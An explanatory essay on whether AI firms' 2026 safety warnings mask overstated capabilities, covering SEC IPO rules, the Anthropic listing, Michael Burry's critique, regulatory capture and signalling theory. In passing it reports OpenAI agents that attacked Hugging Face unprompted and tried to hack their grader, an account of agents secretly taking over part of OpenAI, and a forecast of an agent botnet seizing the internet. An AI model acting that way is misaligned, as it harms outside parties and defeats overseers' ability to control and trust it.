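# Whether AI safety regulation can be a cover for overstated capabilities, and how investors and regulators assess claims about AI performance

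## What happens when an AI company sells shares to the public?

In 2026, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, warned that their systems could become dangerous and asked governments for regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, were preparing to sell shares to the public at the same time. Critics, including the investor Michael Burry, said the warnings advertised the companies' products and hid their weaknesses.

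Some people who take the danger seriously share a little of that suspicion. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, called the safety fears "deeply valid" but wondered whether apocalyptic fears of the future are easier to talk about than concerns of the present. People in this dispute tend to conflate three questions: whether a company gains from its warnings, whether the warnings are true, and whether its statements about what its products can do are true. An answer to one does not settle the others, since a company can profit from warning about a real danger.

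### Four terms

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do, now or soon, such as "our model can find and repair a fault in a large program without help". A safety claim is a statement about how dangerous a system is or how well its developer manages the danger, such as "our filters stop the model from explaining how to make nerve gas". Much of the argument concerns statements that are both. For example, a developer that announces its model can break into a bank's computers is giving a warning and also telling potential customers and investors that the model is very good at hacking.

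A company overstates a capability when its claim is stronger than its evidence. For example, it might say its assistant settles nine in ten customer complaints when its own trials show six in ten. The claim is overstated even if next year's model makes it come true, because it is judged against the evidence the company had when it made the claim. AI washing means making false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI, or about the AI's performance, to attract investors or customers. A crude example is an investment firm that advertises stock-picking software while its staff choose the stocks by hand. Anthropic and OpenAI do have AI, so the dispute over their claims is about performance.

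### From confidential draft to first trade

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. In the United States, the company must normally register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, usually on Form S-1. Most of the form is the prospectus, which describes the company to buyers of its shares.

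The company first hires underwriters, the investment banks that manage and sell the offering, and sends the SEC a draft registration statement. Under the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*, staff review the draft confidentially if the company commits to publishing its registration statement and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before any roadshow, the tour on which it pitches the shares. The 15-day rule still applied to both large and small companies after the SEC revised its procedures in March 2025, according to the law firm Fried Frank (2025). Before the roadshow, executives may also gauge big investors' interest in "testing-the-waters" meetings. The law firm Ropes & Gray's guide, *Communications During an IPO*, advises companies to collect any written materials at the end of these meetings, which leaves outsiders little chance to compare the pitch with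 the later prospectus.

SEC staff then send the company comments on the draft. According to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019), they may ask for revisions, more disclosure, or supplemental information that helps them understand a passage. The company replies by letter and amends the draft, and the exchange can go several rounds. An examiner who doubted a sentence about a model's abilities could therefore ask what supports it. But staff concentrate on disclosure that seems to conflict with SEC rules or accounting standards, or that is materially deficient in explanation or clarity. (Information is material if a reasonable investor would take it into account.)

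The SEC staff who review a company's disclosure do not certify that its product works. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, a staff guide for the public, warns that the review is "not a guarantee that a company's disclosure is complete or accurate", and that staff do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in a May 2026 speech, *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing Public Markets*, that the agency "is not a merit regulator". He was defending companies' freedom to send shareholder disputes to arbitration, but the principle applies generally. The company and the others who prepare the disclosure are responsible for its accuracy and can be liable for false statements.

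An independent auditor examines the accounts, and a company of Anthropic's size must supply three years of audited statements. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, described life as a public company in an interview in ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026): "people are checking your balance sheet, the SEC is governing you". A balance sheet doesn't include model test results, and the form requires no equivalent outside opinion on how well a model performs.

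The law limits publicity throughout the process. Under Section 5 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company cannot make written offers until it has filed a registration statement containing a prospectus with a price range, and it cannot complete sales until the SEC declares that statement effective, according to the legal information site Securities Lawyer 101 (2026). The SEC reads "offer" broadly, so upbeat remarks about how fast a company or its sector is growing can count, because they shape investors' views before they have the prospectus. Lawyers call a breach of these rules gun-jumping. The period of limited publicity, known as the quiet period, begins no later than the hiring of the underwriters and lasts until 25 days after the offering, according to Gibson Dunn's *Communications during the IPO Process Best Practices and Pitfalls* (2025).

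These limits leave a large gap, because a company may generally keep talking about its business and products as it normally does. For a frontier developer, that can include launching a model with a table of scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models) or publishing a report on the model's dangers. Investors read these too, and no SEC examiner clears them first. On the day OpenAI disclosed its confidential filing, ABC News reported, its chief executive Sam Altman also published goals that included an automated AI researcher and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a form of AI that surpasses humans at many tasks. A goal is weaker than a capability claim, but a hopeful investor may confuse the two. Atkins called the gun-jumping rules a "spider web" and wants to reform them considerably.

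Once the S-1 is public, executives and underwriters can pitch the shares to fund managers and other investors in a roadshow. According to Ropes & Gray, until the registration takes effect, the company may make offers orally, but written offers must take the form of a preliminary prospectus. The main check on the spoken pitch is the company's and the banks' own lawyers, who have the liability rules in mind.

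When the company has resolved the SEC staff's comments, it asks the SEC to declare the registration effective. Staff will not do so if they have reason to believe that the disclosure is materially incomplete or inaccurate. This check is limited by what the staff know about the technology.

Next, the underwriters recommend a share price, and the company decides. They base the recommendation on the "indications of interest" they have already collected, which list how many shares each client would buy and at what price. The underwriters also investigate the company before they sell its shares, a process called due diligence. Their motives are mixed because, according to the SEC bulletin, they are typically paid a percentage of the offering price, while their investing clients want a low price.

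Once the shares start trading on an exchange, analysts publish ratings and the company must file quarterly and annual reports. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. Underwriters may buy shares in the first days to hold up the price. Founders, staff and early investors have often agreed to a lock-up, a promise not to sell their shares for typically 180 days.

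### The listings of 2026

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also has a large AI business, raised $75 billion when it went public in June. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was founded by former OpenAI leaders in 2021, announced on June 1 that it had filed confidentially to go public. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own confidential filing on June 8, explaining, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it".

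Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, so under the 15-day rule its roadshow could start on November 10. On November 18 the SEC declared the registration effective, and Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reported that the company had expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78. The $83 price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

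Published totals for the money raised differ because they count different shares. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gave the company's own proceeds, while *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) gave the total for the whole offering, which was a record. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) reported a larger sum, because the underwriters had used their option to buy more shares and seven companies had bought stock privately at the same price.

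| What the total counts | Shares | Gross amount |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own shares, at pricing | 956 million | $79.4 billion |
| The above plus shares that existing holders sold | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| The above plus the underwriters' option | 1,127 million | $93.5 billion |
| The above plus the private sale | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion |

The seven private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and TSMC. They are well placed to judge AI products, but they also make or rent out the chips and computing power that AI developers buy, so their investment is not independent evidence for Anthropic's claims.

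Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that Anthropic had set aside up to 20 percent of the shares in its IPO for retail investors. Trading opened on November 19 under the symbol ANT. That day, according to Dina (2026), in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*, staff could sell a tenth of their shares, and the brokerage Needham issued a "buy" rating with a price target of $150. Needham was not among the 22 banks Anthropic named to manage the offering.

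Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50. They fell to near $97 within about half an hour and closed at $97.17, up 17 percent on the offer price, on a day when the Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The shares later fell further. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026) gives a close of $91.88 on Friday, December 4, after a one-day jump of 10.98 percent, which implies a close of about $82.79 on December 3, just under the offer price. Anyone who bought at the opening trade and held was down about 18 percent by that Friday.

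These swings don't reliably show how investors judged Claude's abilities. At $83 a share, a value of $1.5 trillion implies roughly 18 billion shares, of which the public offering covered about 6 percent, and the SEC warns in its bulletin that a limited supply can drive up the price of a sought-after stock steeply. The SEC also publishes its comment letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect, or about December 17 in this case, so buyers in November could not see whether an examiner had questioned anything Anthropic said about its models.

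OpenAI, valued at $852 billion in June, was still private in early December. Altman said in September that events around AI safety made this "an ill-advised moment to go public", as Garfinkle reported, and when pressed on the date he answered "not 2026". On November 4, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a conference that he expected the company to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

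### Why capability claims matter to the price

Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to Oreskovic. At that pace it would take in about $44 billion in a full year, and its $1.5 trillion valuation is about 34 times that amount. The company also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but most of it comes from the accounting for convertible notes. These are debts that holders can exchange for shares, and they can grow on paper as the company's value rises. Even setting that loss aside, buyers at $83 a share were paying mainly for profits the company had not yet made.

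Those profits depend heavily on what future models can do. A calculation with invented numbers shows the scale. Suppose Anthropic would be worth $3 trillion if its models come to do most office work reliably, and $300 billion if they remain useful assistants that need constant checking. A price of $1.5 trillion then implies a probability of about 44 percent for the first outcome, because 0.44 × 3 + 0.56 × 0.3 is roughly 1.5. An announcement that persuaded investors to raise that probability by ten percentage points would add $270 billion to the company's value, about eight times its revenue for those nine months, even if it brought in no new customers that quarter.

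Investors are unsure about more than the models' abilities. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes". The doubts he listed were about the size of the market and about moats, or lasting advantages over competitors. A company earns little from a very capable model if a rival sells an equally good one for less.

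Revenue puts some limit on exaggeration, because business customers pay for what the models do now and can stop paying. A thirteenfold rise in revenue in a year is hard to explain if the products do not work, and it is better evidence of present ability than anything an executive says on a roadshow. It is much weaker evidence about the models of 2028, on which a good part of the $1.5 trillion depends.

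## How could safety warnings hide exaggerated capabilities, and who says they do?

On the night of Sunday, September 13, 2026, Michael Burry accused the leading AI companies of talking about danger to serve themselves. Burry became famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 financial crisis. He was replying on X to executives who had just called for slower AI development. Griffing (2026), in *‘Big Short’ Maven Michael Burry Argues AI Companies Are Hyping Panic*, reproduced his four claims:

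1. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, are not AI and will not become AGI, so "there is nothing AI to slow down".
2. Competitors are catching up fast, and slowing down benefits the companies already ahead.
3. IPOs need hype and puffery, and "we are so awesome it could become dangerous" is both. (Puffery is praise too vague for anyone to prove false.)
4. The talk is cover for slowing growth that the companies cannot control, at a time when their IPOs look likely to slip.

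### The statements Burry was answering

On Saturday, September 12, the heads of four rival AI developers endorsed a slowdown within nine hours. The week before, researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and his former employer OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the sequence of endorsements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed at 7 p.m. In an interview released the same day, Altman attributed OpenAI's IPO delay to safety work.

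In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement), which he thought had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

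He proposed three steps: having outside evaluators work inside each company, setting common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He did not propose to stop training models. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

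The botnet forecast is both a safety claim and a capability claim, since it predicts that agents will soon be extremely good at hacking.

The companies had also issued warnings alongside commercial news before September. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, reported in June that within a single fortnight both companies had published papers calling for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for IPOs.

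Burry has financial interests of his own. In November 2025, *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that his fund had disclosed put options, contracts that gain value when a share price falls, on the chipmaker Nvidia and the software company Palantir. The $1 billion was the value of the shares the options covered, and Burry paid far less for the options. These holdings are too old to show what he stood to gain in September 2026, but TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash* (2026) reported that he wanted a market crash to stop the OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warning solely because he has a motive to sway investors should dismiss Burry's reply for the same reason.

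His post conflates several ways a warning might help a company, and other critics add one more. Only some of these require the company to have exaggerated what its models can do.

### Danger as an advertisement

Investors discount boasts because every company makes them. A warning sounds more like a confession, so they may be less skeptical of it. Reporters will also repeat "our product could bring down the internet" when they would ignore "our product is excellent". Listeners then infer that a system dangerous enough to do that must be good enough for office work, which the company could not have conveyed as convincingly by advertising. The warning usually concerns a future model, so no customer can check it yet.

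This can also work as publicity for a company whose claims are true. The warning hides a weakness only if the models are less capable than it implies, so critics who use this argument to allege concealment need separate evidence about the models' capabilities.

Burry's third claim is a short version of the argument. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, a blog post published two days later, Trent (2026) called existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) Anthropic's marketing department. Trent pointed to three events in the days before Amodei's essay: Coxon resigned, Anthropic's alignment lead Evan Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe within ten years above 10 percent, and Anthropic published a report on criminal misuse of Claude. Coxon's resignation is weak evidence for this argument, because he told the public that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly,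 which a company would be unlikely to arrange as marketing.

The suspicion goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2. It could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI withheld the full version, saying that people might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released a small version immediately, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers thought the secrecy had mainly produced headlines. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, titled his response "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019.

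GPT-2, which critics often cite as proof that danger talk is hype, is a poor example of an overstated capability. When the full model came out, it wrote about as well as OpenAI's samples had suggested. The feared misuse did not appear in the nine months between the announcement and the full release, so OpenAI's safety claim looked too pessimistic for that model.

In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel named the wider pattern "criti-hype", meaning criticism that both feeds on hype and feeds it. He argued that academics and journalists took companies' claims about their products at face value and turned the promised benefits into threats. For example, a critic who warns that an advertising system can control people's minds has accepted the seller's account of how well the advertising works. In 2026 Burry and Trent made a related complaint about the sellers themselves.

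Defenders of the companies reply that the fear of AI is older than the companies themselves. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 62-page record of a debate from October 2013 in which Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. He did not work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, so it seems unlikely that he invented the fear to sell shares 13 years later. But the record does not show why he published his essay in that particular week or why he chose the botnet example, and he could have been sincere and still timed the essay to suit his company.

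A profit motive also does not make a warning false. A roofer who reports a leak will earn money from the repair, but the homeowner still needs to check whether the roof leaks.

Danger can also put buyers off. In *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, argued in October that poorly controlled agents had made legal liability a major new problem for AI companies, and that their valuations were becoming harder to justify. If he is right about liability, companies take a risk when they advertise a product's danger to raise its price.

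### A slowdown as an excuse

Suppose a company has told investors to expect a large improvement with each new model, but the next one is only slightly better. The company can admit that progress has stalled or say that it is holding back for safety reasons. The second explanation protects the share price and may also improve the company's reputation.

This mechanism depends more directly on overstated capabilities than any of the others. The company must first promise progress it cannot deliver, then falsely claim that it could go faster.

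Burry's fourth claim is close to this, but he wrote "growth" and didn't say whether he meant growth in the models' abilities or in the companies' sales. The difference matters because cheaper rivals can slow a company's sales even while its models improve. Griffing took him to mean growth in the industry.

AI companies would certainly have a motive to hide slowing sales. Ed Zitron, a writer who regards the whole AI boom as a bubble, argued in *AI Is Slowing Down* (June 2026) that the industry needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to sustain itself. He calculated that Anthropic had committed to spending roughly $375 billion on chips and computing power, and said it would need to reach its projected revenue of $174 billion a year by 2029 to pay for it. A company with such bills would not want investors to hear that demand was weakening. But it would also have good reason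 to avoid the word "slow" altogether, so publicly calling for a slowdown would be an odd way to hide weak sales.

Altman attributed OpenAI's postponed IPO to safety work. Burry treated delayed IPOs as a sign of weak growth. Marcus, writing a month later, suggested that price wars with Chinese developers and doubts about OpenAI's revenue projections were part of the reason. All three explanations would predict a delay, so the delay is weak evidence for any one of them over the others.

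In one version of the argument, the models work well but cost too much. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race to build the largest models may not be the best sales pitch. A hypothetical developer that spends $10 billion on a new model every six months would cut its spending from $20 billion a year to $10 billion by building one a year instead. Shareholders might welcome that, as long as the company's competitors slow down too.

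The usual reply is that delay is expensive. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, argued that developers recoup much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors match it and profit margins shrink. Every week of delay shortens that period. Ball has an interest here as well, since the news site Semafor was identifying him as an OpenAI employee by July.

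His argument applies strongly to a company that delays alone, but less so to a coordinated slowdown, which would prolong the profitable months by keeping rivals from releasing something better. Amodei all but concedes this in his essay, where he wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as a reason for companies to agree, but a skeptic can fairly read it as a sign that the sacrifice is small.

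Amodei said that technical progress had sped up, the opposite of what Burry suspected. Anyone hiding a stall would have to say something like that, so his statement alone does not refute the theory. The performance of later models can still refute it, because customers use each new version for real work and outsiders test it, which makes a plateau difficult to hide for more than a release or two.

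### Rules that burden rivals

Regulatory capture means that regulated companies shape the rules to their own advantage. In the simplest case, the rules cost every company about the same amount. If audits and safety reports cost $50 million a year, Anthropic, with revenue running at about $44 billion a year, would spend around a tenth of one percent of its revenue on them and keep its customers, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half.

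This accusation became common in 2023. That May, Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. In October Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture of the AI industry. LeCun feared that the rules would shut out open models, which anyone can download and run. Meta was then giving away such models, so he had a commercial stake too.

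David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, revived the charge on the night of the September statements. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, Berkowitz reported, without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". (He also offered the alternative that it was an election-season psychological operation.)

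Dave Karpf, who studies the manifestos of technology executives, makes a more careful case in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He thinks that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. But he describes Amodei's plan as a set of proposals that all benefit Anthropic, since the government would require every company to adopt testing practices that Anthropic already has. He also notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

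By that last standard, OpenAI did better than Anthropic because it postponed its IPO while Anthropic went ahead. Yet Karpf trusts Altman less than Amodei, so judging executives by their sincerity can give a different answer from judging them by their conduct.

Two other episodes support a commercial reading. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI is just software* that in July 2026 Ball was pressing the White House to stop US companies from using Kimi K3, a Chinese model that competes with OpenAI's. A leaked draft of a bill that Anthropic had written would have overridden a good deal of state law, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing because of this. He takes the danger of extinction very seriously, so he cannot be objecting because he thinks the danger is invented.

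Regulatory capture works just as well when the capability claims are true, and probably better. A company seeking protective rules needs to convince legislators that the technology is dangerous, which is easiest when the danger is real. Strong models cause real incidents, which lead to hearings and then to rules. If the models were weak, an inquiry might reveal that, and the case for licensing would fail.

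The critics' own arguments support this. Karpf describes Anthropic as currently winning the AI race. Sacks warned that a slowdown would let China catch up, which would matter little unless American models were worth catching up with. Evidence that Anthropic wants rules that suit it is evidence about its motives, but it doesn't show whether Claude performs as advertised.

Amodei acknowledges that his support for regulation has led to accusations of hype and regulatory capture. His main answer is that Anthropic adopted the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) adds that the evaluators have begun work and that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation before addressing safety. These replies partly meet Sacks's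 challenge, although letting evaluators in is much easier than holding back a model.

Alexander cites older evidence from 2017, when Amodei worked at OpenAI and hired a policy adviser named Page Hedley. Hedley proposed that AI developers form a coalition to avoid an arms race. As he recalled it to the *New Yorker*, OpenAI's Greg Brockman could not see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking how it could raise money and win. Brockman, at least, did not see coordination as a way to make a profit. But OpenAI was then a small laboratory with no product to protect, and the same policy can be worth much more to a market leader.

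Amodei's view of when to pause AI development raises a similar question. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei now says a pause made little sense at the time because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic had also only just launched its first Claude model that month and had a lot of catching up to do.

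### Attention drawn from present harms

Newspapers and legislators can only cover so much, so if they focus on extinction, they may pay less attention to harms that AI companies are already causing. This benefits the companies because a future catastrophe has no victims who can sue yet and no immediate cleanup costs.

Two days after the executives' statements, Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting the future as a choice between an AI apocalypse and an AI paradise distracts the public from data centers and the military use of AI while technology executives get rich. According to NeoTeo's *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today’s harms* (2026), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru makes a similar argument and adds that talk of extinction can obscure who is responsible for what a system does.

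Gebru had said much the same in reply to the 2023 pause letter. She and her colleagues Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and neglected the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also complained that the letter presented futuristic versions of problems that were already hurting people. The letter did not come from OpenAI or Anthropic, so a company can benefit from a distraction it did not create.

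Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, argued in a 2023 interview with *Fast Company* that the greatest risk from AI came from the corporations that control it, and that speculation about conscious machines drew attention away from them. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in a 2024 essay in *Noema* that calling AI "superhuman" reduces human intelligence to the performance of tasks and leaves out much of what matters about being human. In her view, the word does harm even when nobody intends it as a distraction.

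These critics disagree about the models. Lennard's argument would hold even if the models were superb, since a very capable system would still need data centers and armies would want it even more. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) calls doomsday scenarios absurd and says the constant focus on them has made AI's existing harms harder to address. But he does not treat the fear as a corporate invention, and he welcomed Coxon's account because it revealed what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic actually think.

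The science writer Philip Ball does blame the companies. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he calls the prospect of AI destroying humanity a story that the industry imposed. Alexander replies that many people outside the industry believe it too. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10 percent or higher. The survey is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few companies made the story up, though it doesn't show that the researchers are right.

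Some evidence from September suggests that talk of extinction doesn't crowd out other subjects. Berkowitz described a public that was panicking about doom and also disliked data centers, and legislators who wanted to stay in session to deal with AI. Anger about one danger may well spread to the others. Besides, the attack on Hugging Face by badly controlled software had already happened, so it counts as a present harm.

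### Do Burry's four claims fit together?

Burry's first claim is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. If there is nothing to slow down, a slowdown cannot help the leading companies. He could answer that LLMs are useful software that doesn't deserve the name AI. His second claim could then stand, but the first would only be a dispute about a word. Companies can train language models more slowly whatever anyone calls them, and agents attacked Hugging Face whether or not they count as intelligent.

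Burry himself had treated the technology as powerful earlier in the year. *Michael Burry Warns SaaS Firms Are Downplaying AI Revenue Risks* (Jain, 2026) reported that in May he said Anthropic's agents were threatening the business of established software companies. He also sorted those companies by how exposed they were, from "Fortress" to "Wood". On August 31, two weeks before his post about the slowdown, he recommended a long account by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel of OpenAI agents that had secretly organized themselves and taken over part of the company, as *Michael Burry Highlights Same AI 'Terminator Risk' as Bill Ackman* (Benzinga, 2026) reported. Recommending the account does not prove he agreed with it. The May warning is stronger evidence that he thought the technology was capable, because software that can't do much would not threaten established companies.

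The second claim also needs a condition that Burry left out. A slowdown helps the leaders only if their competitors have to slow down too. If OpenAI and Anthropic held back while Chinese developers did not, they would give up their lead. Amodei makes this point in his essay when he limits any slowdown among democracies to the size of the American lead over China.

The third and fourth claims are in some tension, because a company gains less from hyping an IPO it is about to postpone. They are still compatible, since the company might want to keep private investors enthusiastic in the meantime. The forecast that IPOs would slip was half right, as OpenAI had announced its delay the day before the remark, but Anthropic went public in November.

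Burry's argument becomes consistent if he gives up the first claim. He would then be arguing, roughly, that large language models are valuable but competitors can copy them quickly, so growth is slowing. On this view, a coordinated slowdown would protect the leaders, and talk of danger helps to keep their valuations high until they can sell shares. An investor could reasonably hold that view, but it is a theory about competition and share prices, and it could be correct even if every capability claim the companies had made was true.

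## Are a company's warnings evidence that it exaggerates?

Suppose two AI companies each announce that their next model could cripple the internet. One has nearly finished such a model, while the other has a mediocre model and an upcoming share sale. An investor without inside information learns something from the announcement only if one kind of company is more likely to make it than the other. Critics who treat a warning as evidence of exaggeration therefore need both a motive for the weak company to issue it and a reason to think the strong company would have kept quiet.

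### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much such talk can convey. In its model, someone with private information sends a message, and a listener who understands the sender's motives chooses an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, when neither side would gain by behaving differently, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

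In an example with invented numbers, a company knows how good its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, and investors think every value is equally likely. Investors want an accurate estimate, but the company wants their estimate to be 0.1 above the truth. The company can usefully send only two messages, "modest" if the value is below 0.3 and "strong" if it is above. Investors who hear "modest" estimate 0.15 and those who hear "strong" estimate 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. The cutoff is 0.3 because a company at exactly that value wants an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65.

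"Strong" therefore covers 70 percent of all possible models. If the company wants investors to overrate it by 0.25 or more, even this limited communication fails, and investors do best to ignore whatever the company says.

Crawford and Sobel also showed that talk conveys more when the two sides want similar things. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker can reveal everything when interests are identical, while a listener gains nothing by listening when they are directly opposed. A company selling shares and an investor buying them have nearly opposite interests on the price. A government preparing for cyberattacks has more in common with the company, which would also suffer in a disaster, so an official can reasonably give the same warning more weight than a share buyer does. The official has less reason to do so if the company also wants rules that burden its rivals.

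Many real statements can't be fully checked but still carry some penalty for lying. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers this case. A prospectus is one example, because a company can be liable for false statements in it. An executive's essay is usually closer to cheap talk, in which lying carries no penalty, especially when the essay predicts what someone else's future model might do.

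### Acts that cost something

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer could tell more productive workers from less productive ones before hiring them. In his example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2. Education does not change what they produce, but each unit of it costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, perhaps because the more productive workers find studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else.

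If the employer requires 1.5 units of education, a less productive worker who gets them ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 he would earn without them. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so he chooses to study. Only the more productive workers study, so the employer's belief about education turns out to be correct. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has the same effect.

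The employer can learn from a worker's education here because getting it is harder for less able workers than for more able ones. If it were equally hard for both groups, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing, however hard it was.

The better workers also profit from their education, since 1.25 is more than 1. So a signal doesn't have to be a sacrifice. On Spence's account, critics who dismiss an AI company's act as meaningless must show that a company with worse products could have gained from it in the same way. They often assume it is enough to show that the company itself gained.

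Spence added that an act can signal one ability and not another. So an act that shows an AI company is concerned about danger may reveal little about how well its model works.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Of 1,000 AI companies, 300 overstate what their models can do. Warnings are issued by 80 percent of the exaggerators and 70 percent of the accurate companies, while 10 percent of the exaggerators and 30 percent of the accurate companies take a certain costly action.

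| What the company does | Exaggerators | Accurate companies | Chance that such a company exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a warning | 240 | 490 | 33% |
| Issues no warning | 60 | 210 | 22% |
| Takes the costly act | 30 | 210 | 12.5% |
| Does not take it | 270 | 490 | 36% |

An investor who starts with a 30 percent estimate that the company exaggerates should raise that estimate only slightly after a warning but lower it a lot after the costly act. The new odds are the starting odds multiplied by the ratio of the two rates. For a warning, that gives 3/7 × 80/70, or 24 to 49, which is a probability of about 33 percent.

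The result depends on that ratio. If only 20 percent of accurate companies issued warnings, a warning would be substantial evidence of exaggeration, raising the estimate to 63 percent. But the heads of four rival developers all endorsed a slowdown in September. Unless all four companies exaggerate, at least one accurate company also issues warnings.

The ratio could be above or below one, because a company with a poor model needs free publicity more, while one with a good model has more to warn about. If these effects roughly cancel out, the ratio is close to one.

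Further warnings from the same company add very little evidence, because a company willing to publish one essay warning about AI is usually willing to publish ten. With the numbers above, an investor who wrongly treated ten essays by one chief executive as ten independent pieces of evidence would raise their estimate from 30 percent to 62 percent.

### What the companies' conduct cost them

The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* argued in June 2026 that the companies give up nothing by publishing safety research and calling for international coordination, and that their real commitments were their product launches and IPO filings. One of the papers it described was Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark called for a coordinated slowdown or pause. In the same warning, Anthropic disclosed that Claude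 had written more than 80 percent of the code recently merged into the company's codebase, a figure that could also be used to market Claude.

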